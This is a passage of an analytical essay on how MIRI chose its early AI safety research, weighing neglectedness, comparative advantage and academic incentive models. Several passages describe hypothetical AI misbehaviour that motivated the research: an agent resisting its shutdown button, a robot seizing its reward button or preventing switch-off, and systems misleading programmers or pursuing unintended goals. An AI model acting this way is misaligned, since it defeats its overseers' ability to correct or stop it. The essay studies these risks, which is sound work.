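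In favor of funding agent foundations, he thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand with more money alone, whereas most technical safety work needed staff time too. However, he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Agent foundations was much less useful for this because few AI researchers were interested in it.

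Dewey favored funding at least some of this work, enough to keep gathering evidence about whether it would apply and to give other researchers a chance to encounter it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about paying for expansion. He also warned that parts of his assessment were very likely mistaken.

His 10% is the same as the invented chance in the example, yet he did not conclude that the next theorist was worth 20 times as much as anyone else. One reason is that he was comparing theory with other alignment research, which was also a tiny field. When both options have few people, neglectedness hardly separates them, and the chance of success and the value for building the field matter more. The division-of-labor argument for theory is much stronger when the alternative is crowded robustness research than when it is other neglected alignment work.

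### When neglect is a poor guide

A topic may be neglected because experts have looked at it and found it unpromising. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem "for bad reasons", such as caring too little about future generations. Mainstream AI researchers may well have ignored catastrophic risk for that reason, but it doesn't explain why people who did care about the risk were also unimpressed by agent foundations.

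Dewey had evidence on this from 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked its own technical advisors, as well as seven computer science professors and a graduate student, to review five MIRI papers. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, though Open Philanthropy called this conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisors thought versions of the research direction could be valuable if pursued effectively.

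Dewey considered whether the reviewers had misunderstood an unfamiliar style of work. He thought this explained only part of the result, because their descriptions of the papers were generally accurate and some found a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar novel and impressive. Other MIRI topics, such as value specification and error tolerance, had interested AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so MIRI's outsider status could not explain why its agent foundations work did so much worse.

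Dewey also gave a counterexample. He believed, on the advice of a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy. Yet it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would expect of such good work. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not extend this explanation to AI researchers, because he knew of no comparable group of experts who vouched for the rest of agent foundations.

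Experts' lack of interest in a topic should count against it more if they rarely ignore good topics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of proposed topics are promising, and that experts ignore 40% of the promising ones and 90% of the others. The chance that an ignored topic is promising is then 0.12/(0.12 + 0.63), or 16%. This is roughly half the original 30%, a small reduction compared with a hundredfold difference in headcount. If experts ignored only 2% of promising topics, the chance would fall below 1%, which could cancel out a 20-to-1 advantage. Dewey's decision theory case suggests that experts miss good work more often than that, but it is a single case from another discipline.

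Returns may also increase while a field is very small. A lone researcher has no colleagues to catch errors and may spend years working out which questions to ask. *Against neglectedness* points out that this groundwork can make later work more productive, so the tenth person may achieve more than the first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure, because the first people to explore a problem also produce valuable information about whether it is worth pursuing. The formula k/R cannot hold at the start, where R is zero and the next person would have infinite value. With perhaps six people working on the control of superintelligence in 2014, the field was close to the range where the formula is least reliable.

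*Against neglectedness* makes a related objection about problems that yield almost nothing until someone completes the solution, and names Friendly AI as a possible example. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, whether it comes early or late. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem is also all-or-nothing, and its logarithmic curve comes from uncertainty about how much work is needed, so the objection is weaker than it looks. However, if people know that a problem will take at least 1,000 person-years, ten researchers working for a few years have almost no chance of solving it, and their work is useful only if many others follow. This makes recruiting those others more important than the k/R formula implies.

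The example also treats the 10% chance that theory matters as independent of how many people work on it, but the two are probably connected. If advanced AI turns out to need a theory of idealized reasoning, mainstream researchers may notice problems that only such a theory can fix, and some will begin to work on it. Dewey expected at least some informative failures to appear in earlier, less dangerous systems. Suppose 190 mainstream researchers would join the original 10 in the cases where theory matters. The next theorist is then worth 0.10 × k/200 = 0.0005k, the same as the next of 1,000 relevant experimenters, so theory loses its whole advantage. Supporters of theory-first work therefore have to argue that these researchers would join too late, either because the theory takes decades to develop or because the first clear failure is a catastrophe.

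## Comparative advantage between a small group and academia

The comparisons so far counted only the number of people on each problem and ignored differences in skill between researchers. MIRI claimed a "comparative advantage" when it turned to mathematics in 2013. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything with less labor.

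### A worked example

Suppose an academic can produce 2 units of theory or 6 units of robustness work in a year, and a safety researcher can produce 1 unit of either. The academic is better at both, but gives up 3 units of robustness work for each unit of theory. The safety researcher gives up only 1, so the safety researcher should do the theory.

If the academic splits the year evenly between theory and robustness and the safety researcher does only robustness, together they produce 1 unit of theory and 4 of robustness. If the academic does only robustness and the safety researcher only theory, they produce the same 1 unit of theory and 6 of robustness.

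Neglectedness plays no part in this calculation, which doesn't use the number of people working on each problem and holds even if returns never diminish. Comparative advantage can also favor the less neglected problem. If the academic could produce 6 units of theory or 2 of robustness, the academic would give up only a third of a unit of robustness for each unit of theory. The safety researcher should then do robustness and leave theory to the academic, even if nobody had started on the theory yet.

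### If academics do not respond

Ricardo's result assumes that both sides want both goods and exchange them. The gain in the example comes from the academic, who moves half a year of work from theory to robustness because someone else is doing the theory. An academic who already spends the full year on robustness for career reasons will produce 6 units whatever the safety researcher does.

The safety researcher should then ignore the academic's opportunity costs and fill the most valuable gap. Suppose the safety researcher can produce only half a unit of theory or 2 units of robustness a year. To produce a unit of theory, the safety researcher must now give up 4 units of robustness, while the academic gives up 3, so the academic has the comparative advantage in theory. But if no academic will work on theory, and the first unit of it is worth 10 more units of robustness, the safety researcher's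 half unit is worth 5 units of robustness, which is more than the 2 they could otherwise produce.

The most valuable gap might also be an experiment that academics have no reason to run.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses both arguments. Premise 3 of the division-of-labor argument is that mainstream researchers will not do certain theoretical work. The more firmly this premise holds, the less it matters whether MIRI was relatively better at theory than those researchers. MIRI needed to show that the work was valuable and that its own people could do it. Comparative advantage matters to the extent that academics would change what they do, and in 2013 participants in MIRI's strategy debate disagreed about whether and how academics would change.

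### The 2013 dispute over academics

In MIRI's transcript of that debate, Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky how he compared with academics. Karnofsky granted him one advantage. He thought Yudkowsky chose problems by their importance, a habit effective altruists call cause neutrality, while even brilliant academics choose theirs somewhat randomly. Yudkowsky said there were about five other advantages like that, which Karnofsky and Amodei doubted.

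Yudkowsky's main example was self-criticism. Cipher designers attack their own ciphers, but he saw almost nobody do this with proposals for Friendly AI. Steinhardt answered that his adviser was always telling him to criticize his ideas more, so at least one academic had the skill. Karnofsky added that a field can supply criticism even when its members do not, and he expected people to think harder about Friendly AI once the subject had some credibility. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, whose importance was itself under debate, and asked for one from another field. Yudkowsky named computer security, but that example shows only that training can produce the skill, not that academics lack it.

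Yudkowsky denied claiming rare innate qualities. He said he had simply observed that other people were not making progress, and that he had no firm theory of why. He thought Fallenstein might be developing the necessary skills after many weeks of practice. Karnofsky conceded that neither side's view was testable.

MIRI had an advantage if practice was what counted, but academics could have caught up by putting in the same time. Steinhardt suggested ignoring the quality of newcomers' proposals for at least their first 100 hours. He said that judging newcomers sooner would be like judging Yudkowsky on how well he could implement a machine-learning algorithm.

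Karnofsky also argued that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed a large, decentralized community of excellent academics, and that MIRI should try to turn it into a field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without someone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser, who considered engaging academics a large part of his own job, thought the real disagreement was closer to whether people could safely do most of the work in public. A need for secrecy would be a reason to keep the work in a small group even if academics were eager to do it and better at it.

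Later in the conversation they discussed how to hand problems over to others. Yudkowsky thought he had to solve about 80% of a problem before someone else could do the rest. Amodei thought it was enough to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered. Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's method to attract more people, since it effectively offered them a free paper. In the summary of disagreements that all the participants approved, MIRI gives Yudkowsky's threshold as "80% or 50% solved". Steinhardt and Amodei say in the summary that academics are trained to formalize problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky replies that he treasures people who can do this but does not intend to rely on finding them.

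The transcript contains a small test of these views. Yudkowsky posed a version of the shutdown problem, asking for a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt formalized it as a program that reads a digit every thousand instructions and must stop if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the difficulty, the agent's own incentive to guard the button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem, though he thought researchers should solve others first. Steinhardt, a capable computer scientist, had first formalized the wrong problem, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But a conversation was enough to correct him, without anyone having to solve most of the problem beforehand.

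The need to hand problems over also influenced which ones MIRI promoted. A prominent example was the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same logic, because it cannot prove that everything provable in that logic is true. Yudkowsky did not consider this a big obstacle to building AI, and he thought it might never arise in the right theory. He called it "extremely valuable" because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt was much more excited about the question of how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a utility function it had not been given, but Yudkowsky could not state that problem as precisely. A group that picks problems partly because outsiders can work on them gives up some of its freedom to choose by importance, the one advantage Karnofsky had granted.

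In a January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Muehlhauser said that workshop participants who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI wanted and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. The people who made the most progress kept asking how an AI would use the result. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's caution about handing problems over, although Muehlhauser and his colleagues were the ones judging what was useful. Steinhardt suggested that academics might instead lack interest in decision theory because they think it is irrelevant to AI safety, and he was inclined to agree with them.

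### How rewards allocate researchers

Premise 3 would be more plausible with an explanation of why academics neglect valuable problems. In some of the models philosophers and economists have built of how rewards affect what scientists work on, ambitious scientists take up neglected problems without anyone telling them to.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined *N* chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* people use method *i*, it succeeds with probability

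pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, at most one of the methods can succeed. The community has the best chance if the number of people using method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, k = 0.1, and two methods with chances of 60% and 30%. The best division puts 53 or 54 chemists on the more promising method, which gives the community an 89.4% chance of success. If every chemist picks the more promising method, the chance is only 60%.

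Now suppose the chemists mainly want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance of the prize is pᵢ(n)/n, which falls as a method becomes crowded, so the prize leads some of them to move to the more neglected method even though it is less promising. They settle with 68 people on the better method and an 88.7% chance of success, almost as high as under the best division.

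This only works if success brings similar credit whichever method produces it. If success by the less promising method earned a tenth of the usual credit, the first chemist to try it could expect about 0.3% of a prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody would move.

Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser an example of poorly rewarded work. Specialists in program analysis were already good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but few worked on the much harder problem of writing formal requirements that capture what people intuitively want, because they saw no good approach. He thought more would be interested if someone invented a good measure of progress, since "people tend to work on what they can evaluate". A small group could therefore do a lot of good by inventing such a measure and leaving most of the later work to academics.

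Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people use them. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, the first few people on a method contribute very little, and all 100 chemists are using the better one. A chemist who switches to the other method alone cuts their chance of the prize from 0.6% to about 0.1%. If ten switch together, each has a chance of about 0.8%. Kitcher's solution was laboratory directors who can take their students with them. A nonprofit can serve the same purpose by hiring several people for a neglected problem, and this is a better argument for a group like MIRI than any claim about relative skill.

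Kitcher gives historical examples of useful stubbornness. A few geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out, and they turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley held on to phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, longer than was reasonable, but Kitcher thinks it was still good for chemistry that someone gave the theory every chance. On this view, it could be worthwhile for a few people to work on agent foundations even if the theory probably fails, but the argument does not justify having most of a small field work on it.

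Science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Replication, however, is valuable because it repeats earlier work, and Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages it. A safety group looking for work that academia rewards poorly might therefore replicate other people's experiments rather than study decision theory.

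Scientists can also leave gaps because they do not know what others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success. The reward for joining a project depended on how much the newcomer raised its chance of success. With full information, the simulated scientists divided themselves well between the projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see, with a distance of about 24 covering everyone. At 12 or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. The exact thresholds depend on how densely the scientists are packed, but the result shows that good incentives are not enough when scientists know too little about each other's work. Small groups need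 this knowledge too, since MIRI could only fill gaps in academic work if it knew what academics were doing.

Another model suggests that foundational work belongs in universities. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, compare academics, who choose their own approach, with company scientists, who follow instructions. Scientists accept a wage *R* if they are free to choose and want an extra *z* for doing work they like less. They prefer the useful approach with probability *α*. An academic therefore costs *R* and completes a stage of the research with probability *αp*, while a company scientist costs R + (1 − α)z and completes it with probability *p*. If completing the stage is worth *Π*, the company is the better choice when

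pΠ > z.

Early stages of research are worth less because later ones may fail. In one illustration, a drug worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages, and only one first-stage success in a thousand leads to a finished drug. The first stage is worth about $10 million, so cheap labor can matter more than control. Control matters more at the last stage, when billions of dollars are at stake. Academia should therefore do the early work and companies should finish it. For AI safety, that would put theory in universities and applied robustness in companies, leaving no obvious role for MIRI.

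But universities suit early research only if academics choose the useful approach often enough. Muehlhauser's experience with the workshops suggests that *α* was low for Friendly AI. If it was 0.1, an academic would be a tenth as likely to complete a stage as someone working to instructions. In the model, employers cannot tell in advance which approach a scientist will prefer, but MIRI could look for people who already cared about the problem. Their *α* would be close to 1, and they would not need extra pay to keep working on it. A small group could therefore be useful even if academics were better at mathematics, which is consistent with the advantage that Karnofsky was willing to grant.

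### Carrying results between the groups

Even if each group does the right work, someone has to apply the theory in engineering and report experimental results back to the theorists. In the worked example, specialization gains 2 units of robustness, which is as much as the academic produces in four months. If the academic needs longer than that to learn and apply the safety researcher's theory, they would do better not to specialize.

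As of 2013, Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary AI project that was close to success, because its builders would need to have designed for safety from the beginning. He thought it would probably be impossible to add a Friendly AI architecture to a finished system. He was more comfortable with using outside work in a Friendly AI. When Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might release in ten or twenty years, Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system inside a Friendly AI if people understood the algorithm well.

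Steinhardt saw a sliding scale between these options. He thought that safety methods engineers can add late in development take more technical work to invent, while methods that must be built in from the start take less technical work but much more outreach. Yudkowsky's plan was near the outreach end, although MIRI cut back its outreach that year to focus on mathematics.

Specialization can also make a group worse at using what it imports. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* points out that moving a scientist from one method to another always takes resources, which makes recruitment and training important. Suppose that after several years of theory the safety researcher can produce only 0.2 units of robustness a year instead of 1. The researcher now gives up only 0.2 units of robustness for each unit of theory, so their comparative advantage in theory has grown and the calculation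 favors theory even more. But the calculation leaves out that the researcher has probably also become worse at interpreting experiments and noticing when they contradict the theory. Keeping a few people who do both kinds of work is a reasonable precaution, even if it lowers output in the short run.

### Working inside academia

Safety researchers can also become academics instead of trading with them. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more of them should. Writing for peer review would force them to state concrete problems and would give them regular feedback. Academia also offers experienced mentors, and the public relies on it to distinguish knowledge from quackery. The post accepts that academia is slow and bureaucratic, but holds that independent research should be the exception.

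One commenter replied that the pressure to publish distorts academics' choice of problems. In the commenter's view, they study what current systems allow and pick quick subproblems, so the central difficulties get less attention. The commenter thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years when people needed a solution in ten. The post's author answered that the field could hardly measure its progress, so somewhat distorted targets might be an improvement. This is reasonable if the measurable problems are related to the important ones, but Muehlhauser's workshop participants had worked on closely related problems without producing anything he could use.

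Another commenter proposed dividing the work by comparative advantage. The safety community would state the right problems and distribute grants, and academics would solve the problems once they were well enough defined. The commenter's example was ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs with an annual competition. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 competition by a wide margin. The safety community would build the equivalent of ImageNet and leave academics to build the equivalent of AlexNet. Soares had proposed a similar division in 2015, but he was thinking of mathematical formalization, while this commenter also wanted benchmarks.

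A critic of this plan pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. The critic said the problem had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators had made a disproportionate share of the progress while working outside academia, at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone else replied that universities had produced important methods in the wider field of interpretability, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Both examples are fair, and together they suggest that academics do not automatically lead the work on a well-defined problem. Company laboratories can lead it too, and the two-party example leaves them out.

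The critic recommended deciding project by project, and the post's author agreed. The critic also warned against endowing a professorship in AI safety, expecting the university to spend the money on its professors' existing work and add "AI safety" to the press releases. A grant to a particular professor for a particular project would be easier to judge and more likely to change what the professor does, and the comparative-advantage argument depends on that change.

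## Whether prioritization or the utility-maximizer frame decided the early choices

MIRI's staff made the division-of-labor argument, but that may not be why they chose theory. At least four explanations fit their early choices, and each implies something different about what they should have done as the field changed.

- Prioritization: MIRI chose theory because nobody else was doing it. Its topics should then have shifted as other researchers crowded into some areas and left others empty.
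- The utility-maximizer frame: MIRI's researchers pictured advanced AI as a utility maximizer and wrote down the questions this picture raised. Their topics should have stayed close to idealized agents, whatever other people worked on.
- Prerequisites: they believed that nobody could build a safe system without the theory. They should have kept working on it even if a crowd had joined them.
- Hand-off: they chose problems precise enough for other people to work on. Their topics should have changed once MIRI could make use of a different kind of researcher.

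There is some evidence for all four, and several can be true at once. Documents from 2013 and 2014 deserve more weight than later accounts, because people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were.

### Signs of prioritization

In the 2013 strategy debate that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky first argued that Friendly AI was neglected. Civilization did not seem to be handling it on its own, and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI would do the work itself. Muehlhauser added that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training. By 2013 FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality were doing those things, and MIRI shifted to technical research, as one would expect if neglectedness guided its choices. Neglectedness therefore explains why MIRI preferred technical research to outreach, but not why that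 research was mathematical.

Yudkowsky also described when he would leave a problem to others. He hoped that an AI could eventually work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. If he saw a gradual commercial path to it, he would set the problem aside and let industry produce the understanding. But he said he had more or less set it aside already because it was too difficult, so he made this choice based on tractability rather than neglectedness.

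Yudkowsky's picture of what others neglected was also incomplete. Steinhardt thought people had strong incentives to find ways of giving AI systems complicated goals without writing them out by hand. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt first said he knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky expected that to be true in 30 years as well. Steinhardt then recalled research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers the driver's preferences, such as smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky had not heard of it. Steinhardt agreed that the method was nowhere near a general solution, because people had to label the kinds of road in advance. But a year later, Soares and Fallenstein cited research of this kind as a good start on value learning.

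The agenda lists neglectedness as a criterion but offers little argument that its topics meet it. When Soares and Fallenstein check their topics against the criteria at the end, they cover crowding in one sentence, saying the problems are "certainly not very crowded". Most of the discussion that follows is about whether theory would help. They do explain why they expected the neglect to last. Causal decision theory, despite its flaws, might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system, so developers could succeed without ever repairing it. This is an argument about replaceability, but it works only if safety needs the better theory and capability does not. Someone who rejected that claim would have no reason to care that few people worked on the topic.

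### The 2013 dispute over utility functions and statistical guarantees

The frame is easiest to see in a long argument between Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Amodei on the same day. Steinhardt asked whether designers would have to write an AI's values into it by hand. Yudkowsky imagined a transparent "meta-utility function", a rule that tells the system how to derive its utility function from what it learns about the world. He expected this rule to be about 10% of the work, with the other 90% going into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working while the system improved itself.

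Four of the six topics in the 2014 agenda belong to highly reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein attributed that emphasis to tractability, but Yudkowsky had assigned most of the work to reliability a year earlier, based on what he thought a Friendly AI would look like inside.

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them as literally stated. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and the draws really are independent and identically distributed, he would accept that the next draw has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, gives 1 in 1,002.) But this guarantee does not cover a system that has just become superintelligent, because that system is not another draw from the same barrel.

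Yudkowsky's example was an AI that aims to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by making them happy, and its programmers observe 10,000 happy outcomes. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that such an AI must have a very brittle model of the world, and would probably fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI's model could be perfect. The AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal. A healthy system can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but no observation contradicts a wrong goal.

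This is a strong reply, and it doesn't depend on utility functions. A trained network with no identifiable utility function could also learn to pursue smiles when its trainers wanted happiness. The example therefore supports the claim that testing is not enough, but it gives no particular reason to start from a transparent meta-utility function.

Self-modification gave Yudkowsky a further reason for wanting something like proof. If each change that an AI makes to its own code has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that they are still intact after 1,000 changes is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. He wanted a core that did not add a new risk with each change. The theorems would be about the AI's own reasoning, which could itself be probabilistic. He considered formal logic a bad fit for reasoning about the outside world and did not want the AI to use it for that. Steinhardt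 thought self-modification was a useful way of looking at AI, but only one of several.

Karnofsky then pointed out that everyone had been talking as if people would one day hand an AI a utility function and tell it to maximize. Steinhardt agreed that they had been assuming this and said he had been choosing subtopics that did not depend on it. Amodei proposed an alternative in which the AI explains the steps of its plans and people say whether they make sense, so that human values enter through feedback. Yudkowsky was willing to consider designs with people in the loop, but he thought anyone who skipped the idealized version would be improvising, like someone who builds a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work given infinite computing power.

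When others challenged the frame, Yudkowsky defended it with the prerequisites argument. The frame and the argument are hard to separate in his case, because he thought a complete theory would describe a utility maximizer with unlimited computing power. He also thought the frame would eventually fit even if it did not at first, since a "big soup of heuristics" could turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

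Steinhardt later called classical decision theory a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky replied that its assumptions were very mainstream, but he offered to accept a different framework if someone could use it to describe an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. He was not dogmatic about expected utility, but he put the burden of finding an alternative on his critics. A research group's default framework matters a great deal because it determines which questions people write down first.

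Utility functions appear in much of the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein begin the problem of realistic world-models with an agent whose preferences are encoded as a utility function, and they ask whether some utility function could make an agent switch its preferences on demand. But their questions about logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection don't require a utility function. The six topics all involve an idealized reasoner, and the evidence supports this broader version of the frame.

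### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle is an agent's difficulty in trusting a successor that uses the same logic. It comes from Löb's theorem. If a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. An agent that adopted this rule for everything its successor proves could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

The important evidence for the hand-off explanation is that MIRI's staff justified this problem differently in conversation and in print. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was precise enough for others to work on, and in the 2013 debate he was surprised that people kept taking it for a major barrier to AI. He and a colleague, Marcello, had already tried to solve it to make sure it was not trivial. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle but had still assumed that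 it was a necessary step.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein presented it as one of their technical problems and did not mention its value as a recruiting tool. They argued that an AI might want something like formal verification before making a dangerous change to itself, and that similar obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics. Both reasons can be sincere, but the agenda omits one that mattered to MIRI's senior researcher, so the published criteria are an incomplete record of how MIRI chose.

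Hand-off is a poor explanation for the whole program, though. Yudkowsky kept many questions about how an AI could learn what people value on his list, although he could not state them as crisply. When Steinhardt suggested choosing problems by looking for a difficulty that any solution would have to face, Yudkowsky said that he judged importance by working backward from what a finished Friendly AI would need. He chose which problems to show other people by how crisply he could state them.

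### The 2017 exchange between Dewey and Soares

Dewey's skeptical assessment of agent foundations included his best reconstruction of MIRI's case. In that reconstruction, advanced AI will have huge effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones may be catastrophic. None of these premises concerns how many people work on the theory. Dewey raised replaceability separately, as a reason for a funder to support the work.

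Soares replied that this was a decent summary of why MIRI prioritized the research. His main correction concerned the minor mistakes, by which he meant choices that look small early in the design but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the early-1970s decision to mark the end of a text string in C with a special character instead of storing the string's length, which still causes security flaws. He did not think an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work, and that another likely result was a system whose misalignment the developers could easily see.

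This is the best direct evidence for the prerequisites explanation. Soares had a clear opportunity to say that MIRI did theory because others would not, but he defended the theory on its merits. However, his reply dates from 2017, and he was answering someone who doubted those merits, so he had little reason to discuss crowding.

Dewey then asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI listed several kinds it considered predictable. A system might steer toward extreme solutions, have incentives to mislead its programmers, or optimize something that matches the intended goal at low capability but diverges from it at high capability. MIRI expected the theory to help with many such failures at once, and said it would have had different research priorities if it had expected a very different set of failures.

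All three failures on that list are failures of systems that optimize hard for something. The belief that theory was necessary therefore rested partly on assumptions about what AI would be like, and MIRI said that different assumptions would have led it to do different work. It did not say the same about how crowded the field was.

### The 2016 machine-learning agenda

MIRI's second agenda is a natural test, because the institute changed its subject while the field was growing. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, gives three assumptions behind the agenda: future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, it might arrive within a couple of decades, and building systems that carry out limited tasks, such as curing cancer, would be a good idea. The speaker was not confident of all three, but thought them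 plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

None of these assumptions concerns neglectedness. MIRI added machine learning because its researchers took a different kind of AI more seriously. That same year, Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a more empirical agenda. If MIRI had chosen its work to avoid crowded areas, it would have been odd to enter a part of the field that others were also entering. The move fits prioritization only if MIRI's particular questions were still neglected, as Taylor maintained at the time.

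The utility-maximizer frame partly survived the change of subject. The speaker imagined a robot trained with rewards for making sandwiches. If the robot is capable enough, its best action is to take the reward button and press it itself. A robot that truly wants a sandwich in the room is also a problem, for the same reason as the paperclip maximizer. Walking over and making one might succeed 99.9% of the time, but preventing anyone from switching the robot off could raise that to 99.9999%.

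Other parts of the agenda did not require a utility maximizer. For example, MIRI now posed a version of the 2014 agenda's ambiguity identification problem for a classifier that is trained only on house cats and dogs and then shown a wild cat. An existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning shows how such a classifier could detect the gap in its training and ask about it.

1. The learner keeps a set of models that have done well on past examples, and it assumes that one model in the set is correct.
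2. For each new picture, every model gives a probability that a person would label it a cat.
3. If the models disagree by more than a tolerance ε, the learner declares the picture ambiguous and gets to see a person's label. Otherwise it answers, and it loses the game if its answer is off by more than ε.
4. It uses each label to narrow down the set.

With ε = 0.1, for example, a learner whose models give 0.92 and 0.95 would answer, and one whose models give 0.2 and 0.9 would ask. A learner can win this game with high probability, without asking too often, if its set of models is small or has a simple linear form. Neither condition is realistic for large systems, and a real learner's set is unlikely to include an exactly correct model.

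MIRI tried a weaker assumption. Let Q be the learner's probabilities over possible labeling rules and P the unknown true ones, and suppose that for every rule *f*

Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*)/k.

When this is added up over all the rules under which an action would be catastrophic, the true chance of catastrophe is at most *k* times the learner's estimate. If *k* is 100 and the learner puts the chance at one in a million, the true chance is at most one in 10,000. Early results suggested that a system could do fairly well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings.

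MIRI approached this problem about unusual inputs by choosing definitions and looking for guarantees. It had changed the kind of system it studied but still preferred theory. That fits the prerequisites explanation well and shows that theory-first researchers did not have to study idealized agents.

The accounts of how the agenda ended are later recollections. In an online discussion several years afterward, one alignment researcher wrote that MIRI had made it a lower priority and that the people working on it had left. A member of the team confirmed leaving the following year, but gave personal reasons and said they were no criticism of MIRI. Neither said that other groups had taken over the work, which would have to be true for the prioritization explanation to hold. If a small team broke up for unrelated reasons, the end of the agenda is weak evidence for or against any of the four explanations,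 and its start is more useful.

### The 2018 search for new foundations

The program that followed is a better test, because MIRI explained at length what it was doing and what it had decided against. Soares (2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. They would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their parameters to reduce errors. The new methods did not have to compete on speed or cost, and Soares did not expect them to classify pictures of cats anytime soon.

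By then, larger and richer organizations were discussing AI safety, so MIRI could easily have argued that others would handle robustness. Soares gave a different reason for passing over it. He wrote that even after major progress on the robustness of existing systems, an advanced AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. On that view, robustness work would have been a poor choice for MIRI even if nobody else had been doing it. This is the clearest statement by MIRI's leadership on the subject, and it counts against the idea that MIRI left robustness to others mainly because they would do it.

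His positive reason was "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had the best mathematicians of 1700. He was no longer confused at twenty because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. He thought researchers were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an optimizer at a task.

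The utility-maximizer frame had loosened by this time. Soares worried that developers would train a system hard on one target and get a system that internally pursued another, just as evolution selected people for spreading their genes and got people who use birth control. In that scenario, nobody writes down a utility function and the difficulty comes from the training, but the danger is still a powerful optimizer. Soares also stressed continuity with MIRI's earlier work, saying that readers who were not excited by its research on logical uncertainty and decision theory probably would not be excited by the new work either. While pursuing the new work, he came across a solution to the original version of an agent foundations problem about agents that build successors.

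MIRI's practical constraints had also changed. It had more money, and it could now speed up its research with good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had known how to do so only with an unusual kind of mathematician. Its topics changed along with the people it could employ, much as the hand-off explanation implies. But MIRI also decided at that time to keep most of its results private by default, so it was no longer choosing problems to attract outsiders. This fits better with a broader version of the explanation, in which a small group works on problems that its potential recruits can solve.

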